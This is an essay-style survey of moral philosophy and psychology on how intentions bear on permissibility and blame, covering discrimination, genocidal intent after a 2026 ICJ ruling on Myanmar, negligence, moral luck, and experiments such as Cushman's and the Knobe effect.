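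Scanlon argued instead that buying poison to kill your own wife is wrong for the same reason as buying it for a neighbour who will use it to kill his, which is that you are helping a murder along. He saw that this seems to make too many acts wrong. If the husband has to get up early to reach the shop, then getting up early also helps the murder along, and it seems absurd to call that wrong. Scanlon answered that the husband could get up and then drop his plan, but he could also do so after buying the poison.

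Markoč responds by distinguishing two questions. It is permissible to buy the poison, but not to buy it in order to kill one's wife, because whoever does that is helping to bring about a murder. The two descriptions differ only in what the man intends, so his intention may still seem to matter. Markoč can reply that the intention only identifies which act we are judging, and that the objection to the act is still the objection to killing her. That is a reasonable answer for the man at the shop, but it is less convincing for the gunman, whose shot can't bring about a murder, so it may take both explanations to cover most failed attempts.

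Neither explains why a failed murderer seems to do something worse than a reckless driver who puts a stranger in equal danger. Someone who thinks that intentions affect permissibility can say that the failed murderer's act is worse, while a critic can say that the act is no worse but he deserves more blame.

### Discrimination that nobody meant

When an employer fires a woman because he dislikes women, his reason makes the firing discrimination. People often call this intentional discrimination, but strictly it depends on motive, since his aim is only that she should leave, which is also the aim of an employer who fires a thief. Discrimination doesn't require wishing its victims harm either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives the example of a restaurant owner who discriminates only to make money, by refusing to hire people of a certain race because his customers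 are racists.

Some discrimination involves no reason of this kind. Dinur's *Intentional and Unintentional Discrimination* describes a police officer who mistakes an object in a Black suspect's hand for a gun because of an association she may not be aware of. She would not have made the mistake with a white suspect. Dinur counts this as discrimination but thinks intentional discrimination is worse, because people who treat a belief in a group's inferiority as a reason for acting endorse that belief, and the officer doesn't.

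The encyclopedia tests the claim that a motive can make an act wrong by describing a dismissal that does no lasting harm. A sexist employer fires a woman and convincingly tells her that her work was poor. She soon finds a better-paid job, nobody ever learns his real reason, and women as a group are no worse off. Many people think that he still wronged her, which suggests that his motive matters apart from any harm. But he also lied to her about her work, so the example doesn't isolate his motive. Someone who thinks that only harm makes discrimination wrong can add that the case mainly shows that he is an unpleasant man.

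Suppose that another employer fires everyone under five feet ten. Most of the women lose their jobs and most of the men keep theirs, though he never considered anyone's sex. Benjamin Eidelson argued that such a rule is not really discrimination in the moral sense, though there may be good reasons for the law to forbid it. If it were, he thought, far too much would count as discrimination, including a government's failure to spend more on schools. Deborah Hellman thinks that rules like this can be wrong because they compound an earlier injustice, as when an employer asks for qualifications that past discrimination kept a group from getting. Sophia Moreau compares the employer to a negligent person, because he has not given the women's interests the same weight as other people's.

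Moreau's comparison seems right. If the height rule serves no purpose, the employer resembles the pharmacist who doesn't check the label, and "I never thought about women" describes his fault instead of excusing it. If he runs a fire brigade and the work requires tall people, the rule may be justified. We can decide whether the rule is wrong without deciding whether to call it discrimination. If he had chosen it to get rid of women, the women he fired would have the same complaint about the rule, and perhaps another about his motive.

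### How intentions can matter indirectly

Scanlon (2008) accepted in *Moral Dimensions* that intentions sometimes affect whether an act is permissible, but only because of something else that they reveal or change.

Intentions can show what somebody will do next. A business partner who breaks a promise because he wants to ruin you will probably try again. Likewise, the man with the rat poison can predict from his intention what he will do if he takes it home.

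Intentions can also change what an act means to other people. Often this makes no difference to whether the act is permissible. Pomona College's *Scanlon on Intentions* (2019) retells Scanlon's example of a man who telephones his ailing grandfather only to stop his mother nagging him about it. Something is wrong with the call, but he should try to care more about his grandfather rather than hang up. Discrimination is different, because it expresses the view that some people are inferior. Scanlon thought it crucial that many others share this view, so that its victims lose access to important goods and opportunities. *Widespread Discrimination* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, initially equated the disrespect in discrimination by eye colour with that in other discrimination, but later concluded that widespread exclusion does far more harm. People whom one employer rejects for having green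 eyes can still apply to others.

Finally, intentions matter when people rely on each other's sincerity. A man pretends to worry about a rich relative's health so that she will put him in her will, and she is generous only because she thinks he cares. Scanlon held that he wrongs her by taking advantage of her mistake. Betrayal fits this account well. An informer who befriends a dissident to report her to the police wrongs her from the first friendly conversation. A real friend who blurts out her secret at a party may do her as much damage, but he hasn't been using her trust against her.

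Lillehammer does not think this covers every case. Suppose an official with the authority to check your papers does so only because he enjoys the power. Lillehammer finds it reasonable to think this wrong partly because of the official's reason, even if no widespread prejudice is involved. Scanlon could answer that officials may demand papers only for certain purposes, and that if the check serves one of them, the official's enjoyment doesn't make it wrong. Humiliation is harder for Scanlon to explain. He can say that the remark about the talent competition is wrong because it hurts you, and that it hurts partly because you can see that the speaker means it to. But Lillehammer imagines that you have become so used to this bully that you no longer mind, and thinks you could still regard the attempt to humiliate you as wrong.

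### Genocide

On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya minority in 2016 and 2017. Amos (2026) reports in *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD* that, by the court's account, the security forces killed about 10,000 civilians. Mann (2026) writes in *After Myanmar* that the court had never before held a state responsible for committing genocide, as opposed to failing to prevent or punish it.

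The Genocide Convention covers certain acts committed with intent to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". Klamberg (2026) reports in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that the judges agreed that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence but need not be the only intent. They disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. In *Gambia v. Myanmar*, Cohen and Shany (2026) criticise the court's approach for making it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

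Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, proposed a counterfactual test for genocidal intent. On this test, commanders intend to destroy part of an ethnic group if, supposing their campaign would not do so, they would have some reason to drop it or switch to one that would. They might still go ahead for other reasons, so their willingness to continue doesn't show that they lack the intention. The best evidence of intent would be that they gave up a strategy that spared the group for one that was no more effective but destroyed part of it. Records of their discussions might also show that somebody raised the group's survival as a drawback. The destruction doesn't have to be their final goal, so a government that destroys a group only to win an election still intends to destroy it.

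Kamm found a case that the test gets wrong. Commanders plan to bomb a military facility, which will also kill civilians. The raid is worthwhile only because the civilians' community will be too busy grieving to rebuild the facility quickly. The commanders would call off the raid if no civilians would die, so the test implies that they intend the deaths. The rough test of asking whether a plan would fail without a result has the same implication. Kamm thinks that the commanders bomb *because* the civilians will die but not *in order* to kill them. Similarly, someone may decide to go on living because she will not be in pain, without living in order to be free of pain. Kamm therefore also asks whether the commanders would take some easy, safe and undetectable step to kill the civilians if they unexpectedly survived the raid. If not, the commanders did not intend the deaths.

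The extra question may not settle what the commanders intended during the raid. Killing the survivors would have no purpose except their deaths, and commanders who had been counting on those deaths might still be reluctant to cause them so openly. Kamm had drawn much the same distinction to defend the bystander who turns the trolley in the Loop case, but it did not persuade McMahan.

Kamm's larger question is whether genocide should depend on intent. Suppose that soldiers must set off a bomb to defend their country against an unjust attack. The bomb will kill a large part of an ethnic group, but the civilian deaths will be proportionate. The soldiers are too lazy to act in their country's defence, and they set off the bomb only because they want to destroy the group. Under the Convention they commit genocide. Kamm thinks that their intention is wicked but that the act is permissible and should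 not be a crime, because the country's defence justifies it whether or not they care about that. She compares them with a bystander who stops a street attack only because the attacker is an enemy he would like to injure.

Kamm's verdict stays the same when she changes the case so that setting off the bomb takes more effort than duty requires. This suggests that we don't excuse the soldiers only because they would otherwise have neglected their duty. She proposes revising the Convention so that it does not criminalise acts that other factors justify, even if the agents don't act for the sake of those factors. She allows that genocidal intent might make an already wrong act more serious.

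McMahan could reply that the soldiers do act wrongly, though we should be glad that they set off the bomb. But this would not answer Kamm's objection to the Convention, because a law that forbade the act would forbid soldiers to defend their country until their intentions changed. Her revision would affect very few real cases. Nothing could justify the mass executions that the court found in Myanmar, so they would be crimes under either version.

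Her argument does challenge the idea that the intent makes them crimes. The legal scholar Adil Haque wrote that intent determines the names the law gives to conduct, and that genocide is one of those names. Kamm answers that under the Convention genocide is a crime in its own right, not just a name for other crimes. Keeping genocide a separate crime also has a practical reason, close to Scanlon's point about prediction. The Convention covers attempts, conspiracy and incitement, and it requires states to prevent genocide as well as punish it. Before the killing starts, there may be no disproportionate harm yet, and the perpetrators' intentions may be the best evidence of what is coming.

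## Blame for what nobody intended

The crime of genocide requires an unusually specific intention, but people can go to prison for deaths they neither wanted nor expected. According to the blame claim, nobody is blameworthy for a wrong they did not intend or knowingly do, so these people do not deserve the blame that goes with their prison sentences.

The claim is hardest to judge when an ordinary lapse has a terrible result. Suppose a mother agrees to take her baby son to nursery, which his father usually does. The baby falls asleep in the back of the car. She is worrying about a meeting, and she drives her usual route to work and goes inside without him. If a colleague had asked at eleven o'clock where her son was, she would have said he was at nursery. He dies in the heat of the car. She loves him and has never done anything like this before. She didn't intend or foresee any harm to him,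 and she didn't even know she was leaving him in the car.

### Levels of fault in criminal law

In 1962 the American Law Institute published the *Model Penal Code*, which many American states have drawn on for their criminal law. Section 2.02 distinguishes four levels of fault. A person causes a death *purposely* if causing it is their conscious aim, *knowingly* if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it, and *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. They cause it *negligently* if they should be aware of such a risk but are not. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

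Under strict liability, a person can be guilty without any of these kinds of fault. The Code allows this for minor offences, which it calls violations, and for offences in other statutes if the legislature plainly wanted it.

| Pharmacist | Fault with respect to the patient's death |
|---|---|
| (a) wants the patient dead | Purpose |
| (b) saves time by handing over something that will probably kill | Recklessness, or knowledge if death is practically certain |
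| (c) doesn't check the label | Negligence, if the failure is gross |
| (d) checks a label that somebody has falsified | None, so she could be guilty only under strict liability |
| (e) is sleepwalking | None, and no voluntary act |

Under the Code, the pharmacist in (b) does not knowingly kill her patient, though many people would say she does. She knows only that he will probably die, and the Code counts a result as knowingly caused only if the person is practically certain of it. The pharmacist in (c) would be reckless too if it had crossed her mind that she might have the wrong bottle and she had carried on anyway. The Code requires at least recklessness by default, so negligence is enough only for offences whose definitions allow it.

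The mother was not reckless, because she did not know there was a risk. Whether she was negligent depends on whether forgetting her son was a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take, which is hard to judge because reasonable people forget things. A conviction would not show that she deserves blame, since courts may have other reasons to convict, such as making other parents more careful. Abelard thought a court should punish the woman who accidentally smothered her baby for this reason.

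### The argument that blame is rare

Michael Zimmerman argued in 1997 that people seldom deserve blame for what they do in ignorance, and Gideon Rosen later defended versions of the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) reconstructs it roughly as follows.

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is blameworthy for it only if they are blameworthy for being ignorant.
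2. People can't simply choose what to believe, so they are blameworthy for being ignorant only if the ignorance came from something blameworthy that they did or failed to do earlier.
3. Either they knew that this earlier conduct was wrong, or they were ignorant of that too, in which case the first two premises apply again.
4. So they are blameworthy only if the chain leads back to something they did while believing that they ought not to do it.
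5. Ignorance seldom begins in that way.
6. So people are seldom blameworthy for what they do out of ignorance.

*Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (Harman 2011) describes Rosen's example of a surgeon who orders type A blood for a patient with type B because she has forgotten to double-check the chart. She wasn't thinking about the chart when she failed to check it, so she didn't knowingly do wrong then either. She is to blame if she knew that she tended to forget charts and couldn't be bothered to ask anyone to remind her. If nobody could have expected the lapse, Rosen thought that she is not to blame.

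Zimmerman and Rosen qualified the blame claim. They allowed blame for an unintended wrong if it traces back to a knowing one, much as Aristotle traced a drunk man's ignorance to his drinking. But they defined knowing wrongdoing very narrowly. Zimmerman thought that the wrongdoer must be consciously thinking, while acting, that the act is wrong. Rosen even counted a person as ignorant if they knew that an act was immoral but thought that self-interest mattered more, so a swindler could escape blame by sincerely believing that only fools put morality first. Rosen added that we can hardly ever tell whether a person acted against their own judgement, which would make it hard to blame anybody with confidence.

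The requirement of conscious thought is the easiest part to reject. A burglar concentrating on the alarm system still knows that burglary is wrong, just as he knows his own address. Rik Peels argued that beliefs a person holds but isn't thinking about can be enough for blame. He also doubted that people rarely neglect to inform themselves when they know they should. This seems right, since plenty of people put off reading a safety manual they know they should read.

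Harman objected that ignorance alone does not excuse people. Suppose Alice thinks a white powder is equally likely to be sugar or cyanide, and she spoons it into Bob's coffee. It is cyanide. She didn't know that, but she is obviously to blame. A false belief might excuse someone if the act would be permissible were the belief true. A doctor who forgets to check a patient's chart for allergies need not have such a belief, because she knows she ought to check. Harman concluded that Rosen had given no reason to think this doctor is blameless.

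This objection helps less with the mother, because she does have a false belief of the relevant kind. If her son really were at nursery, there would be nothing wrong with going to her meeting. To blame her, one has to say either that she is blameworthy for her false belief, or that people can be blameworthy for acting on a false belief even if they are not blameworthy for having it.

### Not knowing that it is wrong

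Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, extended the argument from ignorance of facts to ignorance of morality. His example is an ancient slaveholder whose slaves are war captives. Everyone in his society thinks being a slave is a terrible misfortune, but nobody has ever suggested that keeping one is wrong. The slaveholder thinks about morality as much as most people do. Rosen concludes that he acts wrongly but is not to blame.

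Harman compared the slaveholder with Anne, who puts cyanide in Bill's coffee with good reason to think that it is sugar. Anne is blameless because nothing she believes about what she is doing could make her blameworthy. The slaveholder knows that he is holding a person captive and forcing him to work, and Harman thought that this is enough to make him blameworthy. Anne's case shows that people can have an excuse if they don't know what they are doing, but it gives us no reason to think that they have one if they know what they are doing and don't know that it is wrong.

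Harman also pointed out how many people Rosen would have to excuse. One is a father in 1950s America who saves to send his sons to college but not his daughter. Another is a man who grew up in a Mafia family and kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay for protection. *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (FitzPatrick 2008) had argued that people can be to blame for moral ignorance that comes from vices such as arrogance or laziness, even if they don't realise they are being arrogant or lazy. Harman agreed that this covers some cases but thought it underestimates how difficult ethics is. A ruthless businessman may discuss his methods at length with a brother who disapproves, think hard about the arguments, and still reach the wrong conclusion. In Harman's view he is blameworthy anyway, because we ought to believe the moral truths that bear on what we do, and having a false moral belief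 can be a way of caring too little about other people.

The obvious complaint is that this is unfair to people like the slaveholder, who could hardly have been expected to know better. Neil Levy, who has defended a version of Rosen's argument, thinks we can't reasonably expect people to act on reasons they have no way of seeing. Harman accepted that the slaveholder is unlucky, since his circumstances have made him a morally bad person in some respects. Matthew Talbert denied that it is unfair to blame someone who has knowingly and deliberately harmed us.

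The dispute depends partly on what blame is. If it is a kind of penalty, people should have a fair chance to avoid it, and the slaveholder had very little chance. But if it is resentment at how someone has treated us, the slave has every reason to resent his owner, whatever the owner was taught. Harman's view also allows some people with false moral beliefs to be more blameworthy than others, since some care more about the people they harm.

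The slaveholder knows what he is doing, and it is in fact wrong, so he is not a counterexample to the blame claim. Harman objects to the stronger view that blameworthy people must also know that what they are doing is wrong. Careless people are a problem for both views.

### Ill will and too little goodwill

The idea that blame is a form of resentment comes largely from Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson observed that if someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether they do it by accident while trying to help me or out of contemptuous disregard for me. But I will feel a resentment in the second case that I won't feel in the first. We expect a certain amount of goodwill from each other, and we resent people whose conduct shows that they lack it. Philosophers now call this regard or disregard for others the quality of a person's will.

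This account explains why some excuses work. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" show that the man who stepped on my hand could have hurt me while having all the goodwill I could ask for. They don't suggest that he is someone I can't hold responsible. The pharmacist with the falsified label has the same kind of excuse, since she took as much care as any patient could expect.

The pharmacist who doesn't check is a less clear case. She has nothing against her patient, so she shows no ill will in the everyday sense. But Strawson mentioned indifference alongside malevolence, and philosophers generally use "ill will" to mean that a person's will is not good enough. If she skips the label to get back to a conversation, she is treating a chat as more important than the patient's safety, and he can resent that even though she intended him no harm.

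We can often tell whether a careless person cares too little by looking at what else they are careful about. If the pharmacist always counts the till twice and checks the labels on her own family's prescriptions, her failure to check a stranger's label is some evidence that she cares too little about strangers. It is almost no evidence of that if she has checked every label for twenty years and misses one because a customer has just fainted at the counter.

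According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Angela Smith applies the same idea to forgetting. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday has not chosen to, but the lapse may show that the friendship matters less to them than it should. Robert Adams had similarly argued in "Involuntary Sins" (1985) that people can deserve blame for ingratitude, contempt or unjustified anger that they never chose to feel, because morality is partly about what we are for and against, not only about what we decide to do. Both deny that blame must always lead back to a choice. They can easily explain what is wrong with the doctor who interrupts nurses without noticing. He never decided to be disrespectful, but his habit suggests that he doesn't think the nurses' opinions are worth hearing.

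Their approach gives no grounds for blaming the mother, unless her forgetting shows that she didn't care enough about her son. Levy and Talbert suspect that when people blame forgetful parents, they are inferring a lack of concern from the terrible result. That inference is poor. People forget their passports for holidays they have looked forward to for months, and nobody concludes that they didn't want to go.

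### Careless people who care

George Sher thinks people can be blameworthy for lapses that show no lack of concern. In his example, Alessandra goes to collect her children from school and leaves the family dog in the van, as she often does for a few minutes. A dispute about a punishment keeps her there for hours. She forgets the dog and finds it unconscious from the heat.

Sher thinks a person can be blameworthy for a wrong they were unaware of if they should have been aware of it, given the evidence and their abilities, and if their failure came from the attitudes and traits that make them who they are. Alessandra forgets the dog because she is protective of her children and anxious about conflict. Neither trait has to be a fault, but Sher thinks that when we blame her, we are reacting to the whole person who produced the lapse.

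Angela Smith objected that a merely causal connection between a person's traits and a lapse is not enough for blame. Suppose a woman's love of music is central to who she is, and a busker plays so well that she walks into a stranger. The collision comes from her character, but the stranger has no more reason to resent her than if a wasp had distracted her.

Randolph Clarke, in *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission*, argued that someone can be blameworthy for a wrong done in ignorance without being blameworthy for the ignorance itself. In his view, it can be enough that the ignorance falls below the standard for someone with their abilities. The mother would then be blameworthy if she was able to remember her son and nothing serious got in the way. She has remembered him on every other day of his life, so her memory is generally good. But nothing brought him to mind that morning, so her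 case raises the same difficulty as that of the father who forgot to collect his daughter.

Ayars (2021), in *Blaming for Unreasonableness*, agreed that people can be blameworthy without ill will but thought forgetful parents are the wrong example. A better one is Marie, an experienced engineer who must decide whether to close a bridge during a stress test. She always closes a bridge if she thinks the test is too risky. This time the evidence of danger is extremely clear, but she misjudges it and leaves the bridge open. It collapses and kills a pedestrian. We can suppose she was not lazy or trying to save money. Perhaps it was a sunny day, and she found it hard to imagine a disaster. Ayars thought Marie deserves some resentment because she had the evidence in front of her and was able to weigh it properly, though much less than someone who had killed the pedestrian on purpose.

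On Ayars's theory, blame requires a failure to respond properly to reasons, in what a person believes, wants or intends, so people are not always to blame for failing to use an ability they have. Sarah, a cheerleader, is strong enough to catch her teammate Jane and tries as hard as she normally needs to, but her muscles fail her and Jane falls. Sarah could have caught her, and it was her job to, but nobody should resent her for failing. Ayars suspected that memory is often more like Sarah's muscles than like Marie's judgement, since resolving to remember something is like setting an alarm clock and hoping that it will ring.

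This comparison defends the mother well, but it may also defend Marie. If a sunny day made a disaster seem unlikely to her, her mistake looks like something that happened to her, much as forgetting happened to the mother. Ayars can answer that Marie was at least thinking about the risk, and that weighing evidence badly is something she did. But this seems to be a difference of degree. Ayars also relies on the claim that we would still resent Marie even if we were sure she cared about safety. The pedestrian's family might well resent her, but bereaved families sometimes go on resenting a driver whom a court has rightly cleared.

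Courts have been less forgiving than philosophers. In an 1884 Massachusetts case that Ayars mentions, a doctor tried to cure a patient by wrapping her in kerosene-soaked clothes. The court accepted that he did not know how dangerous this was, but convicted him of manslaughter because his ignorance was unreasonable. Ayars doubts that serious punishment is appropriate for people who had adequate concern for others.

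Some writers think that negligence is never blameworthy. Cornell's *The Innocence of Negligence* defends this view and concludes that accident law, which makes careless people pay for the injuries they cause, is not really based on fault. According to a review on the legal scholarship website Jotwell, Cornell sees negligence as a failure to see something, and argues that this undermines attempts to explain its wrongness by a defect of character or will. In one of his examples, a man called Dashiell fails to see a mule, although nothing suggests that he had behaved irresponsibly beforehand or has a bad character.

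Not all negligence is like that, though. One explanation Moore and Hurd (2011) list in *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish* is that careless people sometimes deliberately break a rule about precautions. A pharmacist may not realise she has picked up the wrong bottle, but she knows she has to check every label, and she may knowingly skip this one. Even Zimmerman and Rosen could blame her for that. The mother broke no rule she was thinking of, cared as much as she should, and made no decision that a sensible person would have made differently. If she is blameworthy at all, it is only because she normally remembers her son, and that seems too little to justify resentment.

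### Two careless drivers

People may also be inclined to blame the mother because her son died. Nobody would prosecute another mother who forgot her baby in the car for an hour on a cool day and came back to find him still asleep.

Thomas Nagel raised this problem in *Moral Luck* with the example of a truck driver who has not had his brakes checked recently. If a child runs into the road and the brakes fail, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child runs into the road, he will blame himself only slightly, for the negligence. Philosophers usually retell this as a story about two equally careless drivers, only one of whom kills a child. The difference between them is luck, but most people blame the driver who killed a child much more.

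Blaming people for results they didn't intend can conflict with the intuitive idea that we can't fairly judge people for what is outside their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes two drivers who both took every precaution. One of them kills a dog that runs in front of the car, but we are reluctant to blame that driver more than the other. Nagel suggested that the blame we assign roughly corresponds to the degree of fault multiplied by the seriousness of the result. A driver with no fault therefore gets no blame even if the result is dreadful, while a small fault can bring a great deal of blame if somebody dies. The law similarly punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, although the only difference may be that a bird flew into the path of the bullet.

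Nagel thought people know in advance that luck will affect how they judge themselves. Someone who has left the bath running with a baby in it realises as she races up the stairs that she has either done something awful or merely been careless, depending on what she finds.

Nagel refused to solve the problem by dropping the demand for control, because that demand still seems right whenever we apply it to a new case. But applied consistently, it leaves very little to judge, since people don't control their temperament or the situations they end up in. A man who emigrated from Germany to Argentina in 1930 and led a quiet life there might have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed. Nagel doubted that the problem had a solution.

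Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case against Moral Luck*, deny that luck affects how we should morally judge people. They must therefore explain why the two drivers seem so different, and there are several good explanations. In real life we seldom know exactly how careless a person was, and an accident makes us suspect the worst. The unlucky driver also owes the child's parents an apology and perhaps compensation, which the other driver doesn't owe anyone, just as the successful burglar owes his victim a watch. Even a driver who was not at fault would feel terrible about killing a child. Bernard Williams called this feeling agent-regret, and it is easy to mistake it for a sign of greater guilt.

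Another explanation, from Zimmerman, is that the unlucky driver is responsible for more than the lucky one, because he is responsible for a death, but is no more blameworthy. This fits Abelard's view of the two men who meant to build shelters for the poor. It also seems right about the drivers, because the lucky one would be foolish to think himself a better man. But it leaves open how much blame either of them deserves. In the case of the brakes, we are inclined to say that both deserve only a little. We are more inclined to say that a drunk driver who got home safely is as bad as one who killed somebody.

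This argument is also hard to limit. If luck in results makes no difference to how blameworthy people are, luck in circumstances may not either, and the quiet man in Argentina could be as blameworthy as the officer he would have become. Zimmerman was willing to accept conclusions of this kind. Most people will not accept them, but they can still separate fault from outcome in the case of the drivers. Both drivers actually neglected their brakes, whereas the man in Argentina never did what the officer would have done.

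Susan Wolf, in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, also thought that the two drivers are equally at fault, but that we should expect the unlucky one to feel much worse. A decent person doesn't work out exactly how much of a disaster was their fault and refuse to think about the rest. This seems true of the mother too. Her friends would be right to tell her that she is no worse than many parents who have been luckier with the weather, but they would be appalled if she said so herself at her son's funeral.

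## How people use intent when they judge

Many arguments about intent start from claims about what people think, for example, that most of us blame the unlucky driver more than the lucky one. Scanlon reported the judgments of everyone he had asked about his hospital cases. Psychologists have tested such claims more systematically by giving people short stories to judge and changing one detail at a time.

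### Jenny and the hot metal

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two men, Hal and Peter, who drive home drunk from the same bar on a snowy day. Hal hits a tree and Peter hits a young girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter faced between two and a half and fifteen years in prison for manslaughter. Cushman suspected that people think both men acted equally wrongly but deserve different punishments.

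To test this, Cushman separated three things that usually go together: what a person believes will happen, what they want to happen, and what does happen. In one story, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds a piece of the metal. Jenny either wants to burn her partner's hand or only wants to weld. She either thinks the heat will travel down the metal and burn the hand or thinks the welding is harmless. Then either the heat burns the hand or the partner happens to let go in time. These combinations make eight versions of the story, and Cushman wrote eight versions of each of seven other stories.

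The participants were visitors to a website. Each read eight stories and rated all of them on the same question, either how wrong the act was, how permissible it was, how much blame the person deserved, or how much punishment. Each question had 160 participants. The table gives the percentage of the variation in average ratings, within each story, that each factor explained.

| Question | What the agent believed | What the agent wanted | What happened |
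|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong? | 62 | 21 | 3 |
| How permissible? | 63 | 21 | 3 |
| How much blame? | 50 | 13 | 22 |
| How much punishment? | 38 | 30 | 20 |

Whether the partner got hurt made almost no difference to how wrong people thought Jenny's act was, but it accounted for about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. People blamed Jenny a little even when she burned her partner without wanting or expecting to. So the blame claim does not simply describe what most people think.

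People rated Jenny's welding as more forbidden if she wanted to burn her partner, and this made about as much difference when she thought the welding was harmless as when she didn't. This bears on whether a bad intention can make a permissible act wrong. Cushman's own view was that someone who gives a guest a cake hoping it is poisonous, but not believing at all that it is, does nothing wrong. The participants seem to have been closer to McMahan, who thought that the nephew's hope of an inheritance changed the morality of sending his uncle out into the storm. Thomson could reply that they were judging Jenny and not what she did. The experiment can't rule this out, because participants who had come to dislike Jenny could express it only by rating her act as more forbidden.

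In another experiment, the partner always suffered a burn. In some versions Jenny caused it. In others the partner let go in time, then picked up a different piece of hot metal. When Jenny had tried to burn her partner and failed, people gave her less blame and punishment if the partner was burned in this other way than if nobody was hurt. This is hard to justify, because an unrelated injury does not make a failed attempt to harm someone any less blameworthy.

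Cushman explained the result by proposing that people judge in two ways at once. They ask who caused the harm and what the agent had in mind when acting. When the partner picks up the other piece of metal, Jenny didn't cause the burn, which counts in her favour. When nobody is hurt, there is no harm to attribute to anyone, so people judge her only by what she had in mind.

### Accidents and carelessness

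Cushman took people's blame for accidents as a sign that they react to the harm itself. But they may also think that the person was careless, and that Jenny, for example, ought to know that heat travels through metal. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) report in *Mental states*, a review of the research, that people tend to infer more negligence when an act turns out badly, and that this explains part of the extra blame. Enoch and Marmor said much the same about the unlucky driver. Perceived negligence isn't the whole explanation, because Kneer and Machery found that people wanted heavier penalties for severe harms even after allowing for how negligent they thought the person had been.

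The tendency to infer negligence from bad results supports Levy and Talbert's suspicion that people blame forgetful parents because of how things turned out.

Accidents also seem to be harder to judge than failed attempts. Cushman reports that when Liane Young and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged different cases, they found signs of mental conflict only for accidental harm. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people who have to do another task at the same time still notice that a harm was accidental, but they condemn it more harshly than people who can concentrate, while their judgments of failed attempts don't change. Kupfer and colleagues also report that Young and Saxe (2011) found that people consider a failed attempt to harm someone just as wrong as a successful one. Abelard held the same view, but he also thought the two deserved equal blame.

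Small children often blame people equally for accidental and deliberate harm. By the age of four or five they are less likely to call an accident "naughty", but they keep basing punishment on results until about seven. People over sixty become harsher about accidents again. Kupfer and colleagues think neither group is simply ignoring what was in the person's mind, since both seem to give a lot of weight to whether the person was careful.

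### The chairman and the environment

Participants in these experiments are told what the agent believed and wanted. In ordinary life, people have to decide for themselves whether an act was intentional. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found in 2003 that their answer depends on whether the act did any harm.

In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story. In the first, the chairman of a company hears that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much money as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The second version replaces "harm" with "help". Of those who read the first version, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read the second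 said he had helped it intentionally.

The chairman's state of mind seems to be the same in both stories. If "intentionally" means "on purpose", he neither harms nor helps the environment intentionally, since he aims only at profit. If it means "knowingly", he does both intentionally. Most people's answers fit neither meaning. This is awkward for the view that we first decide whether an act was intentional and then use the answer to judge how bad it was, because people seem to do some of this in the opposite order.

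The finding has held up well. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated the study in *Many Labs 2*, a large replication project. The difference between the two groups was 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in Knobe's original, according to *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the two stories to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found an even larger gap, with 90.5% saying that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and 7.5% that he helped it intentionally. However, an article in Persian, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* (roughly, "Assessing the replicability of the Knobe effect"), reports that the effect did not appear in an Iranian sample with a variety of scenarios.

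Philosophers disagree about the explanation. Knobe thinks that moral considerations help to determine what counts as intentional, so people are using the concept correctly. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman thought that the answers had more to do with conversation. We say "He didn't do it intentionally" to excuse someone, and people who are angry with the chairman don't want to sound as if they are excusing him. Nobody has a similar reason to say that he helped the environment intentionally. In a reply, Knobe noted that Adams and Steadman accepted the finding about how people talk but doubted whether it reveals how people think. Others, including Thomas Nadelhoffer, think that people's wish to blame the chairman leads them into a mistake.

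The German survey offers some evidence against the simplest version of Adams and Steadman's explanation. It asked how much blame the chairman deserved before it asked whether he had acted intentionally, so people had already been able to condemn him. But someone who had just given him the maximum blame might still feel that answering "no" to the next question would take some of it back. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues point out that some people don't show the effect and that its size varies between groups. For example, it was weaker among first-generation immigrants and stronger among managers. They conclude that no single explanation is likely to be true of everybody.

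On a scale from 1 to 6, participants gave the chairman who harmed the environment an average of 5.2 for blame, but gave the chairman who helped it only 2.4 for praise. The low praise fits the credit claim, since the chairman who helped has as little interest in the environment as Kant's shopkeeper has in honesty. The 110 people who said that the other chairman had not harmed the environment intentionally still gave him 3.7 for blame. They apparently thought that knowing about the harm and not caring was enough for blame.

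### Poison and urine

People may also give intent more weight for some kinds of wrong than for others. Young and Saxe compared harmful acts, such as poisoning a colleague's coffee, with acts people find disgusting, such as incest or rinsing one's mouth with urine. Participants thought it much less wrong to poison someone by accident than on purpose, but only slightly less wrong to rinse one's mouth with urine by accident. Some psychologists took this as evidence that people use separate mental systems to judge harm and impurity.

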